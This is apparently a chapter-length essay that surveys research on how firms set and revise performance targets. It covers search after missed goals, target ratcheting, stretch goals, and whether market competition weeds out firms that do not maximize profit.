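| Problemistic search | Wide search and risky changes | Little search or change |
| Threat rigidity | Few changes and familiar methods | No specific prediction |
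| Shifting attention | Risks if managers focus on the target, caution if they focus on survival | More room for risk than just above the target |
| Slack search | Little money for experiments | More experiments |

More than one of these can operate in the same firm. A company far above its target might fund more laboratory research but be less willing to replace its best-selling product.

### One goal met, another missed

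Managers with several goals have some choice about whether to see their results as a failure. Those who want to think well of themselves may pay more attention to whichever goal they are doing better on. If they instead attend to goals strictly in order of importance, success on a minor goal shouldn't matter until they have met the major one.

Keil, Syrigos and colleagues (2023), in *(In)Consistent Performance Feedback and the Locus of Search*, studied how large drug companies responded to missed and beaten targets between 1993 and 2021. They treated success in late-stage clinical trials as the companies' main goal and success in early-stage trials as a secondary one. When late-stage results fell below the aspiration level, companies turned more to unfamiliar diseases and to drug candidates from outside the firm. This fits Cyert and March's idea that search widens when a problem is serious.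 But if early-stage results were above their aspiration level, the pattern reversed, and companies stayed closer to what they knew.

Keil and colleagues conclude that managers were protecting their self-image, but there may be a simpler explanation. Good early-stage results mean that a company already has promising drugs of its own and less need to buy candidates from others, so even a company that cared only about profit might buy fewer.

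In a 2005 study of how investment banks chose partners for underwriting deals, banks slightly below their aspiration level tended to choose from their existing networks, while those far below it were more likely to go outside them. This is further evidence that the size of the shortfall affects where firms look as well as how much they change.

### What the pooled studies find

Many studies of this question disagree, so several teams have combined the results. Kotiloglu, Chen and Lechler (2021) pooled 113 studies in *Organizational responses to performance feedback*. They argue that most of the conflicts make sense once researchers distinguish between kinds of feedback, kinds of action and the conditions in which firms act.

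*Unfinished business* (Blettner, Kotiloglu and Lechler, 2023) is a larger meta-analysis, covering 205 studies and about 3.4 million firm-years. Below the aspiration level, the average correlation between performance and the firm's response was −0.076, so firms responded more as their results got worse. Above it, the overall relationship was not significant. Blettner and colleagues report that both findings agree with earlier meta-analyses, including the one from 2021.

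A correlation of −0.076 means the size of the shortfall accounts for about 0.6 percent of the differences in how firms respond. The true influence may be somewhat larger, because researchers must guess each firm's target and simple correlations don't adjust for other differences between firms. Even so, a manager who knew only how far a rival had missed its target could predict very little about what the rival would do next.

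The pooled results also differ from the radio study, where performance mattered more above the aspiration level than below it. Radio stations may be unusual, or success may affect some of the actions researchers have studied differently from others. A successful station has an obvious reason to keep its format, while a successful manufacturer may want to build another factory.

Blettner and colleagues then split the results for performance above the aspiration level by whether each correlation was positive or negative. Better performance went with stronger responses in the positive group, where the average correlation was 0.087, and with weaker responses in the negative group, where it was −0.077. Sorting the results this way guaranteed that the averages would have opposite signs, and the averages don't identify which firms respond in which way. They do suggest that the differences are real,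 because the samples are so large on average that chance alone would probably produce correlations much closer to zero.

Verver, van Zelst and colleagues (2019) combined 263 results from 156 studies in *Understanding Heterogeneity in the Performance Feedback* to find out what causes the differences. The average effect ranged from −0.106 to 0.055 and varied with the type of aspiration level, the measure of performance, whether the study looked at search or change, and the firm's age, ownership and industry. These effects are all small, but positive and negative effects in different settings can cancel out in an overall average.

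Whether missing a target seems to make firms more or less active also depends on which actions researchers count. Keil and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which firms with larger shortfalls became less likely to buy other businesses and more likely to sell their own.

### Search, change and better alternatives

A format change or a new factory shows what a firm decided, but not how hard it looked for alternatives. A firm may search for a year and find nothing worth doing, or it may accept the first offer that arrives. Keil and colleagues criticize much of the earlier work for treating search and change as the same thing. Many of the studies that try to measure search use research and development spending, which includes institutionalized search. A 2018 review by Hart Posen, Keil and two others also found little research on where firms search. Even the drug study records only the candidates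 companies selected, not all those they considered.

A more serious problem is that firms with no aspiration level could produce the same curve. Sakhartov and Folta simulated 100 agents, none of which had a target, choosing among five strategies over 30 periods, and repeated the simulation 200 times. Agents that chose the same strategy split its income equally, and the total changed unpredictably from period to period. Each agent used past incomes to estimate what every strategy would pay, then chose the one with the highest expected utility after the cost of switching.

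When Sakhartov and Folta applied Greve's statistical model to these maximizers, all four slopes were negative, and the two above the supposed aspiration level were steeper than the two below it. This is probably because poor results lower an agent's estimate of its current strategy, which makes another strategy look better. A radio station that wants as many listeners as possible would also keep a popular format and drop an unpopular one.

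The simulation shows that Greve's results can't rule out maximizing, but not that his stations were maximizing. Sakhartov and Folta recommend that researchers also estimate what a firm could expect from its best alternative. For a radio station, this might mean comparing the likely audiences for different formats. In the simulated data, adding such a measure and allowing for lasting differences between agents removed the false pattern for social aspirations. For historical aspirations, the slope was no longer steeper above the target than below it, but both slopes remained strongly negative, so the maximizers still looked partly like satisficers.

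Real industries may contain both satisficers and maximizers. In a simulated population of 60 percent satisficers and 40 percent maximizers, the same measure failed to detect the maximizers. A more elaborate method that let agents differ in how much they valued wealth did detect them. Most studies of aspiration levels did not use such a test.

### What continues above the target

Successful firms may still be searching even though search has no overall relationship with performance above the aspiration level. A correlation shows whether search rises or falls with performance, but not how much firms search. If a drug company spends 15 percent of its sales on research whether it beats its target by a little or a lot, it is still searching, but the correlation between its performance and that percentage is zero.

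Greve's 2003 book, *Organizational learning from performance feedback*, shows that high-performing organizations quickly lower their rates of market entry and innovation. Greve told INSEAD Knowledge that companies may reduce investment and innovation too much after good results and risk falling behind. But other studies have found that successful firms take more risks or innovate more, sometimes with the help of slack resources.

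Reaching a target seems to remove one reason to search but leave others in place. This is not enough to show that a firm wants only a satisfactory profit, but continued research doesn't prove that it wants ever more profit either. If its rivals are improving, it may need new products just to earn a satisfactory return next year.

Caution above the target also doesn't prove that a firm is content. Blettner and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Lim and McCann, which found that chief executives with more of their pay in stock options were more conservative when results exceeded aspirations. They had more personal wealth to lose if a risky project failed. Such a chief executive may avoid risks to protect her own money, even if the shareholders want her to take them.

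## Do firms' targets rise with success?

A successful firm may keep searching because its target has gone up. Studies find that firms' targets follow their results, often within a year or two. The evidence is mixed on whether targets then overtake results, which would leave a firm dissatisfied even after a good year.

### Two rules for updating a target

The simplest rule sets the new target at a weighted average of the last target and the last result:

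*A(t)* = *αA(t−1)* + (1 − *α*)*P(t−1)*

Here *A* is the aspiration level, *P* is performance, and *α*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the old target. Suppose a firm's first target is 100 and its performance is 120 in every period. If *α* is 0.5, its next targets are 110, 115 and 117.5, approaching 120. If *α* is 0.9, they are 102, 103.8 and 105.4, so the firm comfortably beats its target for years. *Sticky aspirations* (Greve, 2002) attributes the difference in speed to whether managers focus on current or past performance.

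A second rule, which goes back to Kurt Lewin's work on levels of aspiration, starts from the attainment discrepancy. Lant (1992), in *Aspiration Level Adaptation*, tested it against rules that economists use for expectations. It can be written as

*A(t)* = *b₀* + *b₁A(t−1)* + *b₂*[*P(t−1)* − *A(t−1)*]

With *b₀* = 5, *b₁* = 1 and *b₂* = 0.5, the same firm's targets rise from 100 to 115, 122.5 and 126.25, and settle at 130. At that point the shortfall of 10 lowers the target by 5 each period, and the constant *b₀* raises it by 5. The firm beats its first two targets and misses all the later ones, although its performance never changes.

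Without the constant, this version of Lant's rule is the same as the weighted average. Whether success can end the search in this example therefore depends on the constant. Researchers call the tendency to aim above past results "upward striving".

A positive constant keeps the target above a steady level of performance only if *b₀* is greater than (1 − *b₁*)*P*. If *b₁* were 0.9, for example, the target would settle at about 108, well below performance. A firm can also beat its target if its performance grows fast enough. With the original numbers, a firm whose performance rises by 6 every period eventually beats its target by 2 each time, while one whose performance rises by only 3 misses by 4.

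### Do targets overtake results?

Lant studied groups that acted as the top management of simulated companies. The rule based on attainment discrepancy described their targets better than the economists' rules did. The groups also tended to be optimistic, which is what a positive constant would produce. However, people in a management game risk much less by aiming too high than real managers do.

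Mezias, Chen and Murphy (2002), in *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization*, found the same two influences in a real company. A unit's target was higher when its previous target had been higher and when it had done better relative to that target. But a unit that had outperformed comparable units got a lower target than expected from its own record. The researchers attribute this to managers trying to even out results across similar units.

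The constant doesn't seem to have raised these targets above performance. Keum and Ryan (2023), in *Strategic Upward Striving Toward $100 Million Revenue*, report that neither Mezias and his coauthors nor a 2012 study of car dealers' sales targets found evidence of upward striving. Cyert and March had expected aspirations to exceed achievement slightly. Later studies of large firms disagree, and a 2012 review called the question contentious.

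Cyert and March's own formula adds the results of comparable firms to the weighted average. *Adaptive aspirations and performance heterogeneity* (2015), by Blettner and others, studied how the three weights changed at German magazines from 1972 to 2010. Magazines gave more weight to their own past aspirations early in their life cycle, and also as they or their parent company aged. On the verge of bankruptcy, they paid more attention to competitors' performance. These estimates describe how a firm divides its attention. They don't show whether it strives upward, because an average whose weights add up to one can't exceed the highest figure in it.

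*Environmental Context and Organizational Aspiration Determination* (Luo and Shinkle, 2024) covers a broader range of industries, with data on the sales targets in executives' bonus plans at 388 American public companies between 2006 and 2016. In estimates of each year's target, the previous year's sales had a weight of 0.84, the previous year's target had a weight of 0.05, and the industry's median sales had no significant effect. By these estimates, if a company's sales rise permanently by $100 million, its target rises by $84 million the next year and eventually by about $89 million.

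The split between the first two weights is uncertain because past sales and past targets were almost perfectly correlated. The estimated constant was positive, but that isn't evidence of upward striving. Luo and Shinkle had first subtracted the average from each of the main explanatory variables, which changes what the constant means.

Firms may push for faster growth only when a particular figure is within reach. Keum and Ryan found that firms approaching $100 million in annual revenue grew two to four percentage points faster than they otherwise would, a 10 to 20 percent increase in their growth rate. Firms that reached $100 million attracted more analysts, press coverage and new institutional investors, and their chief executives earned more. The researchers inferred the goal from the firms' growth.

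They found no sign that the extra growth reduced profitability or made investment less efficient. This suggests the firms had been growing more slowly than they could, perhaps because investors and boards punish managers who miss a target. If so, managers' ordinary targets were modest by choice, and a chance to get outside attention made them aim higher.

### The ratchet effect

Both updating rules lower a target after a bad year as readily as they raise it after a good one. Managers often suspect that their own budgets and bonus targets only go up. The ratchet effect is the tendency of targets to rise more after good results than they fall after bad ones. (Some economists use the name for the loss of effort that this can cause.)

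Suppose a division's target rises by half of any overshoot but falls by only a quarter of any shortfall, and its profit alternates between 110 and 90. The target will end up alternating between 102 and 106. From 102, a profit of 110 raises it by 4, and from 106, a profit of 90 lowers it by 4. The division earns 100 on average but faces an average target of 104. If the target also fell by half of any shortfall, it would average 100. Even with this asymmetry, the target can keep rising only if profit does, because shortfalls grow as the target rises.

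In LSE Accounting's *Target Ratcheting*, Wim Van der Stede writes that earlier studies found firms raise targets after success more readily than they lower them after failure, but that this doesn't apply to all managers. He and three coauthors used a survey of bonus practices at 666 entities. When weaker managers met or exceeded their earnings targets, firms raised the targets, but they rarely lowered them for weaker managers who missed. Managers with a record of high profitability had relatively easy targets, which firms were slow to raise and commonly lowered after a miss. Firms may attribute a strong manager's bad year to bad luck but keep up the pressure on a weak manager who has a bad year.

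A target can rise and still become easier to meet. If a manager finds a way to raise annual profit permanently from 100 to 120, and her target rises from 100 to 110, the new target is easier to meet than the old one was. *The Ratchet Effect*, which uses nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, reports that senior managers' targets rose after good performance, but that the managers then considered them less difficult. On this evidence, success didn't weaken senior managers' incentives, though the evidence depends on their own judgment of difficulty.

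### Why people hold back

Salespeople and store managers may have more reason to worry. Bouwens and Kroos (2011), in *Target ratcheting and effort reduction*, found that retail store managers who had sold well for three quarters reduced their sales activity in the fourth. Those who did were more likely to beat the next year's target, which the company based on the current year's sales.

CCU, Chile's largest drinks producer, gives its salespeople a monthly goal for each type of product:

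Goal = 0.25 × last month's sales + 0.15 × sales two months ago + 0.10 × sales three months ago + 0.50 × sales in the same month last year

This formula has no constant, so someone who always sells the same amount has a goal equal to her sales. If she sells 100 extra cases this month, her goals rise by 25, 15 and 10 cases in the next three months and by 50 cases a year from now, a total of 100 cases. About half of her pay depends on how her sales compare with those goals.

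Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025), in *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, used a reorganization at CCU to estimate how much this reduces the company's sales. Until August 2016, supervisors in some sales units set goals as they liked, and some raised them much more than others after good sales. The formula then replaced their judgment, so ratcheting increased for some salespeople and decreased for others. When ratcheting fell by one standard deviation, sales rose by 19 percent on average.

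Going from no ratcheting to some reduced sales about twice as much as going from an average level to a high one. Bojilov and colleagues estimate that removing ratcheting entirely would raise sales by 34 to 39 percent, but they treat this as an upper limit because a company can't credibly promise to ignore what it knows about past sales. Laboratory experiments suggest that competition for workers can eliminate the problem, but CCU faces little of it.

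In daily records, sales slowed as salespeople got closer to their monthly goal. They sold 12 percent less on days they began at 90 to 100 percent of the goal than on days they began below 80 percent, and 27 percent less on days they began above 120 percent. Bojilov and colleagues interpret this as deliberate restraint. Some of the slowdown may have other causes, since commission stops rising at 125 percent of the goal and customers who stocked up early in the month need less later.

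A salesperson quoted in a union document said, "I just meet the goals". This sounds like satisficing, but she may want to earn as much as possible over several years and hold back because a record month would make later bonuses harder to get. If so, she should sell more when her employer stops raising goals after good months, whereas the change gives her no reason to sell more if she is content with her current pay. The 19 percent increase suggests that many of CCU's salespeople weren't content.

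### What stretch goals do

Some boards set targets far above past results to prevent complacency. Advocates of these stretch goals usually cite companies that succeeded with them, which leaves out those that tried them and failed. Gary, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance*, assigned goals at random. Participants ran a simulated airline for three rounds of ten years each. In the first experiment, teams of managers had to earn a total of either $60 million (the moderate goal) or $315 million (the stretch goal) by the end of a round. In earlier trials, half of the participants had reached the moderate goal and only a tenth had reached the stretch goal. In the second experiment, 59 students played individually.

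Only 19 percent of the teams and 13 percent of the students with stretch goals reached or nearly reached them in the last round. In the first experiment, median profit was $6 million with the stretch goal and more than $110 million with the moderate one. In the second, it was $185 million with the stretch goal and $138 million with the moderate one. Neither these differences nor those in average profit were statistically significant. But stretch goals made results much more unequal. Among the students, the standard deviation of profit was $527 million with stretch goals and $115 million with moderate ones. A few did extremely well, while others went bankrupt or came close.

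Students with stretch goals changed their strategies more drastically and were more willing to take risks. Their commitment to the goal also fell, from 5.4 to 4.0 on a ten-point scale by the third round, while that of students with moderate goals remained at about 6. Gary and colleagues estimate that students with stretch goals were by then privately aiming for 47 percent less than the assigned figure, but they calculated this from the students' commitment and past profits rather than asking them what would satisfy them. Still, the drop in commitment is good evidence that a board can't raise managers' aspiration levels simply by announcing a higher number.

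Teams with the modest goal of $60 million earned about twice that on average. They could have done so without raising their goal, because a profitable airline keeps making money until the round ends.

### Where should a target sit?

If nothing ever changed, a firm with unlimited time could keep searching until it found the best option. In a changing market, a good option may soon lose its value, so a long search is less worthwhile. *Absolute, average-based, and rank-based aspirations* (Denrell, Zeijen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best response to turbulence depends on how the firm expresses its target.

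In their model, many managers each use one option, such as a product design, whose value is between 0 and 1. A manager whose result meets the target keeps her option, and one whose result falls short picks another at random. In every period, each option has a probability *q* of getting a new random value. The firm wants the shared target that gives managers the highest long-run average result.

Suppose first that the target is a fixed value *c*. Managers who meet it average (1 + *c*)/2, and the others average *c*/2. If a share *F* of managers meet the target, the overall average is therefore (*c* + *F*)/2. In the long run, the number of managers who fall below the target each period equals the number who rise above it, so

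*qcF* = (1 − *c*)(1 − *F*)

At the best target, the firm is indifferent between keeping an option worth *c* and replacing it, so *c* equals the overall average, *F*. Solving *F* = *c* gives *c* = 1/(1 + √*q*).

The firm could instead tell managers to do better than average, or to beat a certain share of their colleagues. The best target of each kind is as follows:

| Chance that an option changes | Best fixed target | Best target relative to the average | Best share of colleagues to beat | Average result |
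|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91 | The average | 9% | 0.91 |
| 9% | 0.77 | The average | 23% | 0.77 |
| 25% | 0.67 | The average | 33% | 0.67 |

As turbulence increases, the fixed target should fall and the rank-based target should rise, while the target based on the average stays the same. All three give the same average result when set correctly. The target of beating the average is the easiest to use because the average falls when conditions get worse, so nobody has to measure turbulence.

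Standards can rise even when everyone's target is a low rank. If each of 100 managers only wants to avoid being last, the worst performer searches for a better option until she overtakes someone, who is then last and starts searching. The result needed to avoid last place gradually rises, although nobody aims for a higher rank. But in a turbulent market, many managers' options lose value at once, and a rule that makes only one person search at a time replaces them too slowly.

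Managers can't all meet a rank-based target at once unless enough of them tie. Suppose a firm sets its targets for a 25 percent chance of change, and its market then becomes almost completely stable. Nearly all managers eventually meet a fixed target of 0.67 and stop searching. If the target is to beat a third of colleagues, a third of the managers are always searching, even as the result needed to meet the target rises. The average result is 0.83 either way, but under the rank-based target two-thirds of managers end up near 1 while the rest average 0.5.

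The same applies to firms that compare themselves with one another. If every firm in an industry wants to be in the top half, some will always be dissatisfied, even if all are earning more than ever. Denrell and colleagues found similar results when they added search costs or let managers return to old options. But when a few options are worth vastly more than the rest, the best rank-based target can fall, rather than rise, as turbulence increases.

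Real firms rarely replace a whole strategy with a random one. *Signposts for Problemistic Search* (Zeijen, Romagnoli and Marengo, 2025) therefore simulates firms that change only parts of their strategy, where the value of one change depends on the others. Each firm has two standards based on its peers. For example, it might search until it is in the top 10 percent but refuse any change that would put it in the bottom 15 percent. Both standards rise as other firms improve.

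The upper standard matters more in the short run and the lower one in the long run. A firm may have to accept poor results for a while to get from a fairly good strategy to a much better one, and a strict lower standard rules this out. Zeijen and colleagues give the example of BlackBerry's maker, which responded to the iPhone with a clickable screen and an app store but was reluctant to give up the physical keyboard. In the simulations, when firms' lower standards were low enough, every firm in a population could eventually find the best strategy. A dissatisfied firm may therefore stay stuck even if it raises its target, because it won't risk a temporary decline.

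## Would competition eliminate firms that do not maximize profit?

A firm may keep the same modest target for decades and then go out of business because a more ambitious rival undersells it. Economists have often argued that this happens so reliably that they can treat every firm as a profit maximizer, whatever its managers want. The claim that competition leaves only firms that act as if they maximized profit is called the market selection hypothesis. If it is right, modest targets can disappear without any manager giving one up, because the firms that have them fail. Economists have since found conditions under which this would happen, and others under which the maximizers would go out of business first.

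### Positive profit or maximum profit?

The hypothesis has two well-known versions, and the earlier one requires much less of a firm. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, doubted that "maximize profit" makes sense as an instruction when outcomes are uncertain. If one project has a higher average profit and another has a smaller risk of loss, neither is the maximum. He argued that profitable firms survive and loss-making firms disappear, whatever reasoning produced their results. A firm only has to do better than its competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners loaf.

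In his main example, thousands of travelers leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, and only one road has gas stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be driving the next day, though none of the drivers planned anything. If the gas stations move to another road, the traffic will seem to have adapted, but no driver has changed route. In the same way, a rise in wages could leave an industry with fewer workers per machine because the firms that relied most on labor would be the most likely to fail. This could happen even if every manager truthfully said he had not adjusted his workforce.

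Alchian also warned against treating a firm's long survival as proof of skill. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about ten after a thousand. A company that has lasted a century may therefore have been lucky, and we can't tell without knowing how many others started with it.

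Milton Friedman argued in a 1953 essay that a business whose behavior is consistent with maximizing its returns will prosper and gain the resources to expand. Any other business will tend to lose resources, and can last only if someone keeps adding money from outside. In his argument, managers don't have to calculate anything, as long as they behave as if they had. Friedman concluded that economists can assume firms maximize profit, largely because this assumption sums up the conditions for survival.

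Suppose a bakery could make a loaf for $2 but makes it for $2.50, and the price is $3. It earns 50 cents a loaf, so by Alchian's standard it is safe. But if bakeries with costs of $2 expand until the price falls to $2.40, the first bakery loses 10 cents on every loaf. The economist Stephen Enke argued in 1951 that strong competition closes the gap between the two versions, because once rivals have pushed the price down far enough, only firms close to the best possible position can make a profit. A monopoly isolated from rivals does not face this pressure.

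*One analogy can hide another* (2009), a study of Alchian's early career, describes how both evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximization came to claim his article as their own. I think the evolutionary economists have the better claim. Alchian thought that firms mostly copy whatever successful firms have in common, such as a standard markup, and otherwise use trial and error. He compared a firm that improves in small steps to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can crawl to the top of one rock but may never reach the top of the mound.

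### Growing out of profits

Sidney Winter (1964, 1971) and Richard Nelson and Winter (1982) explained how selection could work without any firm going bankrupt. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) summarizes the mechanism. Each firm follows a fixed rule for running its business and pays for expansion out of its own profits. The firm with the most profitable rule has the most to reinvest, so it grows fastest and its share of the industry keeps rising.

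Competition can eliminate a badly run firm within a few generations, but it can take much longer to eliminate one that settles for slightly less than the maximum profit. If two firms start out the same size and one grows by 5 percent a year and the other by 4 percent, the faster one has 56 percent of their combined size after 25 years and 72 percent after a century. It needs about 480 years to reach 99 percent. If the slower firm grows by only 1 percent a year, its share falls to 2 percent within a century.

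The mechanism also depends on several assumptions. Nelson and Winter's model has fixed prices, so the most profitable rule remains the most profitable after the firms that use it expand. They acknowledged that the ranking of rules might change in a real market. All firms in the model also have the same technology, whereas a real satisficer might have a patent or a good location that more than makes up for the profit it forgoes by satisficing.

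For competition to eliminate less profitable rules, firms also have to keep their rules long enough for differences in growth to add up. A firm that searches for a better rule when it misses its target may copy a more profitable rival long before it would have disappeared. Satisficing could then help spread the most profitable rule, and an economist who saw only the result might conclude that competition had eliminated the satisficers.

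Finally, for competition to eliminate firms that do not maximize profit, the maximizers have to reinvest what they earn. Suppose a maximizer turns every $100 of capital into $110, and its owner spends 5 percent of the $110 and reinvests the rest. The firm grows by 4.5 percent. A rival with a less profitable rule turns $100 into $108, but its owner spends only 2 percent of that, so it grows by 5.8 percent and eventually dominates.

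### Efficient firms in an inefficient market

Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, dropped the assumption of fixed prices. In their main model, production takes one period, there are no loans or outside investors, and each firm buys its inputs with money kept from earlier sales. They proved that a profit maximizer drives out a firm that keeps earning a clearly lower return, even one in a different industry, as long as the two owners are equally patient. An exception is the only producer of something people need, because the product's price would rise without limit as output shrank.

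So far this supports Friedman. But economists wanted the hypothesis mainly so they could describe whole markets as if all firms maximized profit and resources went where they were most useful. Blume and Easley found that this description doesn't follow from the hypothesis.

In one of their examples, four firms turn the same input into two goods that people want to use together. Suppose the input is steel and the goods are bolts and nuts.

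| Firm | Bolts per unit of steel | Nuts per unit of steel |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.05 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Only A and B should operate. If D gave about a quarter of its steel to A and the rest to B, A and B would together make as many bolts as D does and 0.76 nuts instead of 0.7. A and B could improve on C in a similar way.

But if A has grown too large, there are more bolts than nuts to go with them. The price of bolts collapses, and A makes a big loss and can afford much less steel in the next period. Then there are too many nuts, and B makes the loss. When people need the two goods in nearly fixed proportions, these swings never die down. If that need is strong enough, A and B disappear and only the two inefficient firms survive.

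This is probably because C and D make a more even mix of goods, so price swings hurt them less. A firm that gains 50 percent in one period and loses 50 percent in the next has 75 percent of its capital left, while one that gains and loses 10 percent has 99 percent. In a simulation, a firm like A entered a market of C and D with a third of all the capital and still lost everything. A and B could drive out the others if they merged, because a single owner would balance their output.

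This can happen even if C and D don't maximize profit, so firms that don't maximize can outlast firms that do. However, the example requires very strong complementarity and firms that cannot borrow through a bad period. Saint-Paul, in *How Darwinian Should an Economy Be?*, finds a related problem in a model where successful firms multiply faster than others. Stronger selection brings the mix of firms closer to the best one at any given date, but tends to make the economy less stable.

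Outside investors could solve the problem by moving money to the right firm before each swing. If they all predict prices correctly, they never fund an inefficient firm, so competition has none to eliminate. If some predict badly, the survival of the firms they fund depends on whether these investors lose their money. *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (Blume and Easley, 2010) reports that investors with correct beliefs prevail if people can trade claims on every possible event, all investors are equally patient, and total consumption has a limit. They may not prevail if there are fewer kinds of claims to trade.

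In an example from the 2002 paper, one investor always puts part of his money into a firm that is only 80 percent as productive as another making the same goods. A second investor expects the prices that would hold if everyone predicted correctly. His predictions are wrong as long as the first investor's money affects prices, so he never drives out the first investor unless he starts with more than 99.9 percent of all wealth. Blume and Easley chose the second investor's rule to produce this result, and he would win under some other rules. The example therefore proves that selection among investors can fail, but not that it usually does.

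The economist Tjalling Koopmans argued in 1957 that if selection is the reason to believe in profit maximization, economists should put selection itself into their models. These examples support him, since modeling selection can lead to quite different predictions from assuming that firms maximize profit.

### Why paying out the most can be fatal

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, concluded that when firms face random losses, a firm that maximizes profit is certain to fail eventually, while some firms that don't may survive forever.

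They define profit as the total dividends that owners can expect, with later dividends counting for less because of interest. (If profit meant earnings before any payout, the best policy would be never to pay the owners anything.) The firm's earnings vary randomly, and it closes when its cash runs out. Each extra dollar it keeps makes bankruptcy a little less likely, but the more cash it already has, the less another dollar helps. Above some ceiling, a dollar is worth more to the owners as a dividend than as cash in the firm. The best policy is therefore to pay no dividends until cash reaches the ceiling, and then to pay out any excess.

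The owners of a firm that follows this policy take out any cash above the ceiling, so good years can't build up a larger reserve against losses. Each time the firm reaches the ceiling, there is some chance that a run of losses will use up all its cash before it gets back there. If that chance is 1 percent, the firm has a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred such rounds and less than a 1 percent chance of surviving five hundred.

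Compare this with a firm that pays its owners a fixed amount *w* each year, less than its average earnings *m*. If it starts with cash *y* and its yearly earnings have variance *s*, its chance of surviving forever is

1 − exp(−2(*m* − *w*)*y*/*s*).

Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $10 million, and has $50 million in cash. If it pays out $8 million a year, it has an 86 percent chance of never failing. If it pays out $5 million, the chance is over 99 percent. Its reserves tend to grow, so after some good years even a long run of losses is unlikely to ruin it.

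With interest at 5 percent, a profit maximizer in the same position would set its ceiling at about $36 million and pay out $14 million immediately. Its owners can expect dividends worth about $214 million today, whereas dividends of $8 million a year are worth less than $160 million, even if they never stop. The maximizer serves its owners better, even though it is the one that will fail.

However, the firm may take a very long time to fail. With these figures, a firm that starts at its ceiling lasts about 620 years on average. If the standard deviation is $20 million, the ceiling rises to about $84 million and the average life falls to roughly 120 years. The theorem therefore has little practical importance for a stable business, and Winter's slow competition through growth could end before such a firm fails. The theorem matters more for risky firms with thin reserves.

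Investors might refuse to fund a firm that holds back dividends, but Dutta and Radner argue that this depends on how many equally good firms are looking for money. Suppose investors can get dividends worth $1.20 today for every dollar they put in, and an unusually good project could generate $1.50. Its founder can give investors their $1.20 and leave her own share in the firm as a reserve. Only a founder whose project is barely good enough has to maximize profit to get funding. If anyone could copy the best firm instantly and without limit, selection would eliminate firms that don't maximize, as Friedman expected, because no investor would accept less than the best return. If copying takes time, some founders can still get funding without maximizing.

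New maximizers may keep entering the market, but since each one eventually fails, their average number stays limited. The number of firms that survive forever keeps growing, so in the very long run maximizers become a tiny fraction of all firms. This result counts firms regardless of size and leaves out competition for customers. Dutta and Radner's early work on such competition suggested that maximizers would not be certain to win or to fail. They also note that shareholders or outsiders might take over a firm that piles up too much cash.

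### Hurting a rival more than oneself

In a market with only a few firms, one firm can affect another's profit directly. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, pointed out that this can reward what biologists call spite, which means harming oneself to harm someone else more.

Suppose two firms have no costs, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If each produces 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. Each is maximizing its profit given the other's output. Now one firm raises its output to 6. The price falls to 2, and that firm earns 12, which is 4 less than before but 4 more than its rival's 8. If the market removes whichever firm earns less, it will remove the maximizer first.

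The rival could respond by cutting its output to 3, which is now its most profitable choice. It would then earn 9, but the aggressive firm would earn 18, more than it did at the start. If the rival also raises its output to 6, the price falls to zero and neither firm earns anything. Neither can then get ahead of the other by changing its output, so a contest over relative profit ends at the lowest price the firms can charge without a loss.

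Spite helps a firm survive only if its survival depends on how it compares with the rivals it hurts. With hundreds of firms in the market, one firm's extra output would barely change the price. And if the two firms also compete for capital with firms in other markets that still earn 16, the aggressive firm, earning 12, has fallen behind most of its competitors. Similarly, Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, found that spite can't evolve in a biological model if selection compares each individual with the whole population, but evolves readily if selection depends on local outcomes.

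### Firms that settle for the average

When firms compare themselves with the whole economy, limited aims can lead to higher profits than maximizing. Dixon (2000), in *Keeping up with the Joneses*, modeled an economy of many separate markets with two firms in each. Every firm's aspiration level is at least the average profit across the economy, which Dixon saw as the minimum the capital market would accept in the long run. A firm that reaches its aspiration level keeps its output the same, while one that falls short tries another, with at least a small chance of choosing any possible output.

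In the example above, the two firms would earn the most together if each produced 3 units, which would set the price at 6 and earn each firm 18. A maximizer would instead produce 4.5 units and earn 20.25, leaving its rival with 13.5. But a firm that aims only for the average profit is content with 18 and doesn't look for more. If one firm does raise its output, its rival's 13.5 is probably below average, so the rival starts to experiment and the arrangement breaks down.

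Suppose some markets earn 18 per firm and the rest earn 16. Firms earning 16 are below the average, so they are dissatisfied and keep trying other outputs. Whenever two of them happen to produce 3 each, they stop. More and more markets get stuck at 18 this way, and the average eventually rises to 18. Dixon proved that nearly every market ends up colluding, though no firm has agreed to anything or even thought about its rival. In Dixon's simulations, average profit sometimes dropped sharply as it rose toward this level, because whenever it passed the level at which many markets had settled, all of their firms started experimenting at once.

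The proof depends on strong assumptions. If every firm wanted the 20.25 that some firm had once earned, none would stay satisfied for long. If dissatisfied firms always switched to their most profitable reply, they would not find the collusive outputs by chance. A firm with higher costs than its rival might never reach the average, so Dixon has to give it a lower aspiration level. The model also excludes new firms, though they would have good reason to enter a market with such high prices.

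Firms that imitate the more successful of two rivals in a single market end up charging the competitive price. Dixon cites a 1997 paper by Fernando Vega-Redondo in which imitation within one market has this result, for much the same reason as in Schaffer's argument. Prices can therefore end up very low if firms compare themselves with direct rivals, or very high if they compare themselves with the whole economy.

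*Learning to collude* (Dixon, Sbriglia and Somma, 2006) tested the idea with students at the University of York. In each of ten sessions, nine or ten participants chose among six rules for responding to a rival's output. Each participant's rule played against everyone else's, usually for up to 80 rounds, and after each round participants learned their own profit and the average. The researchers classed six sessions as ending near the collusive profit, two as ending near the profit of ordinary maximizing rivals, and two as ending in between.

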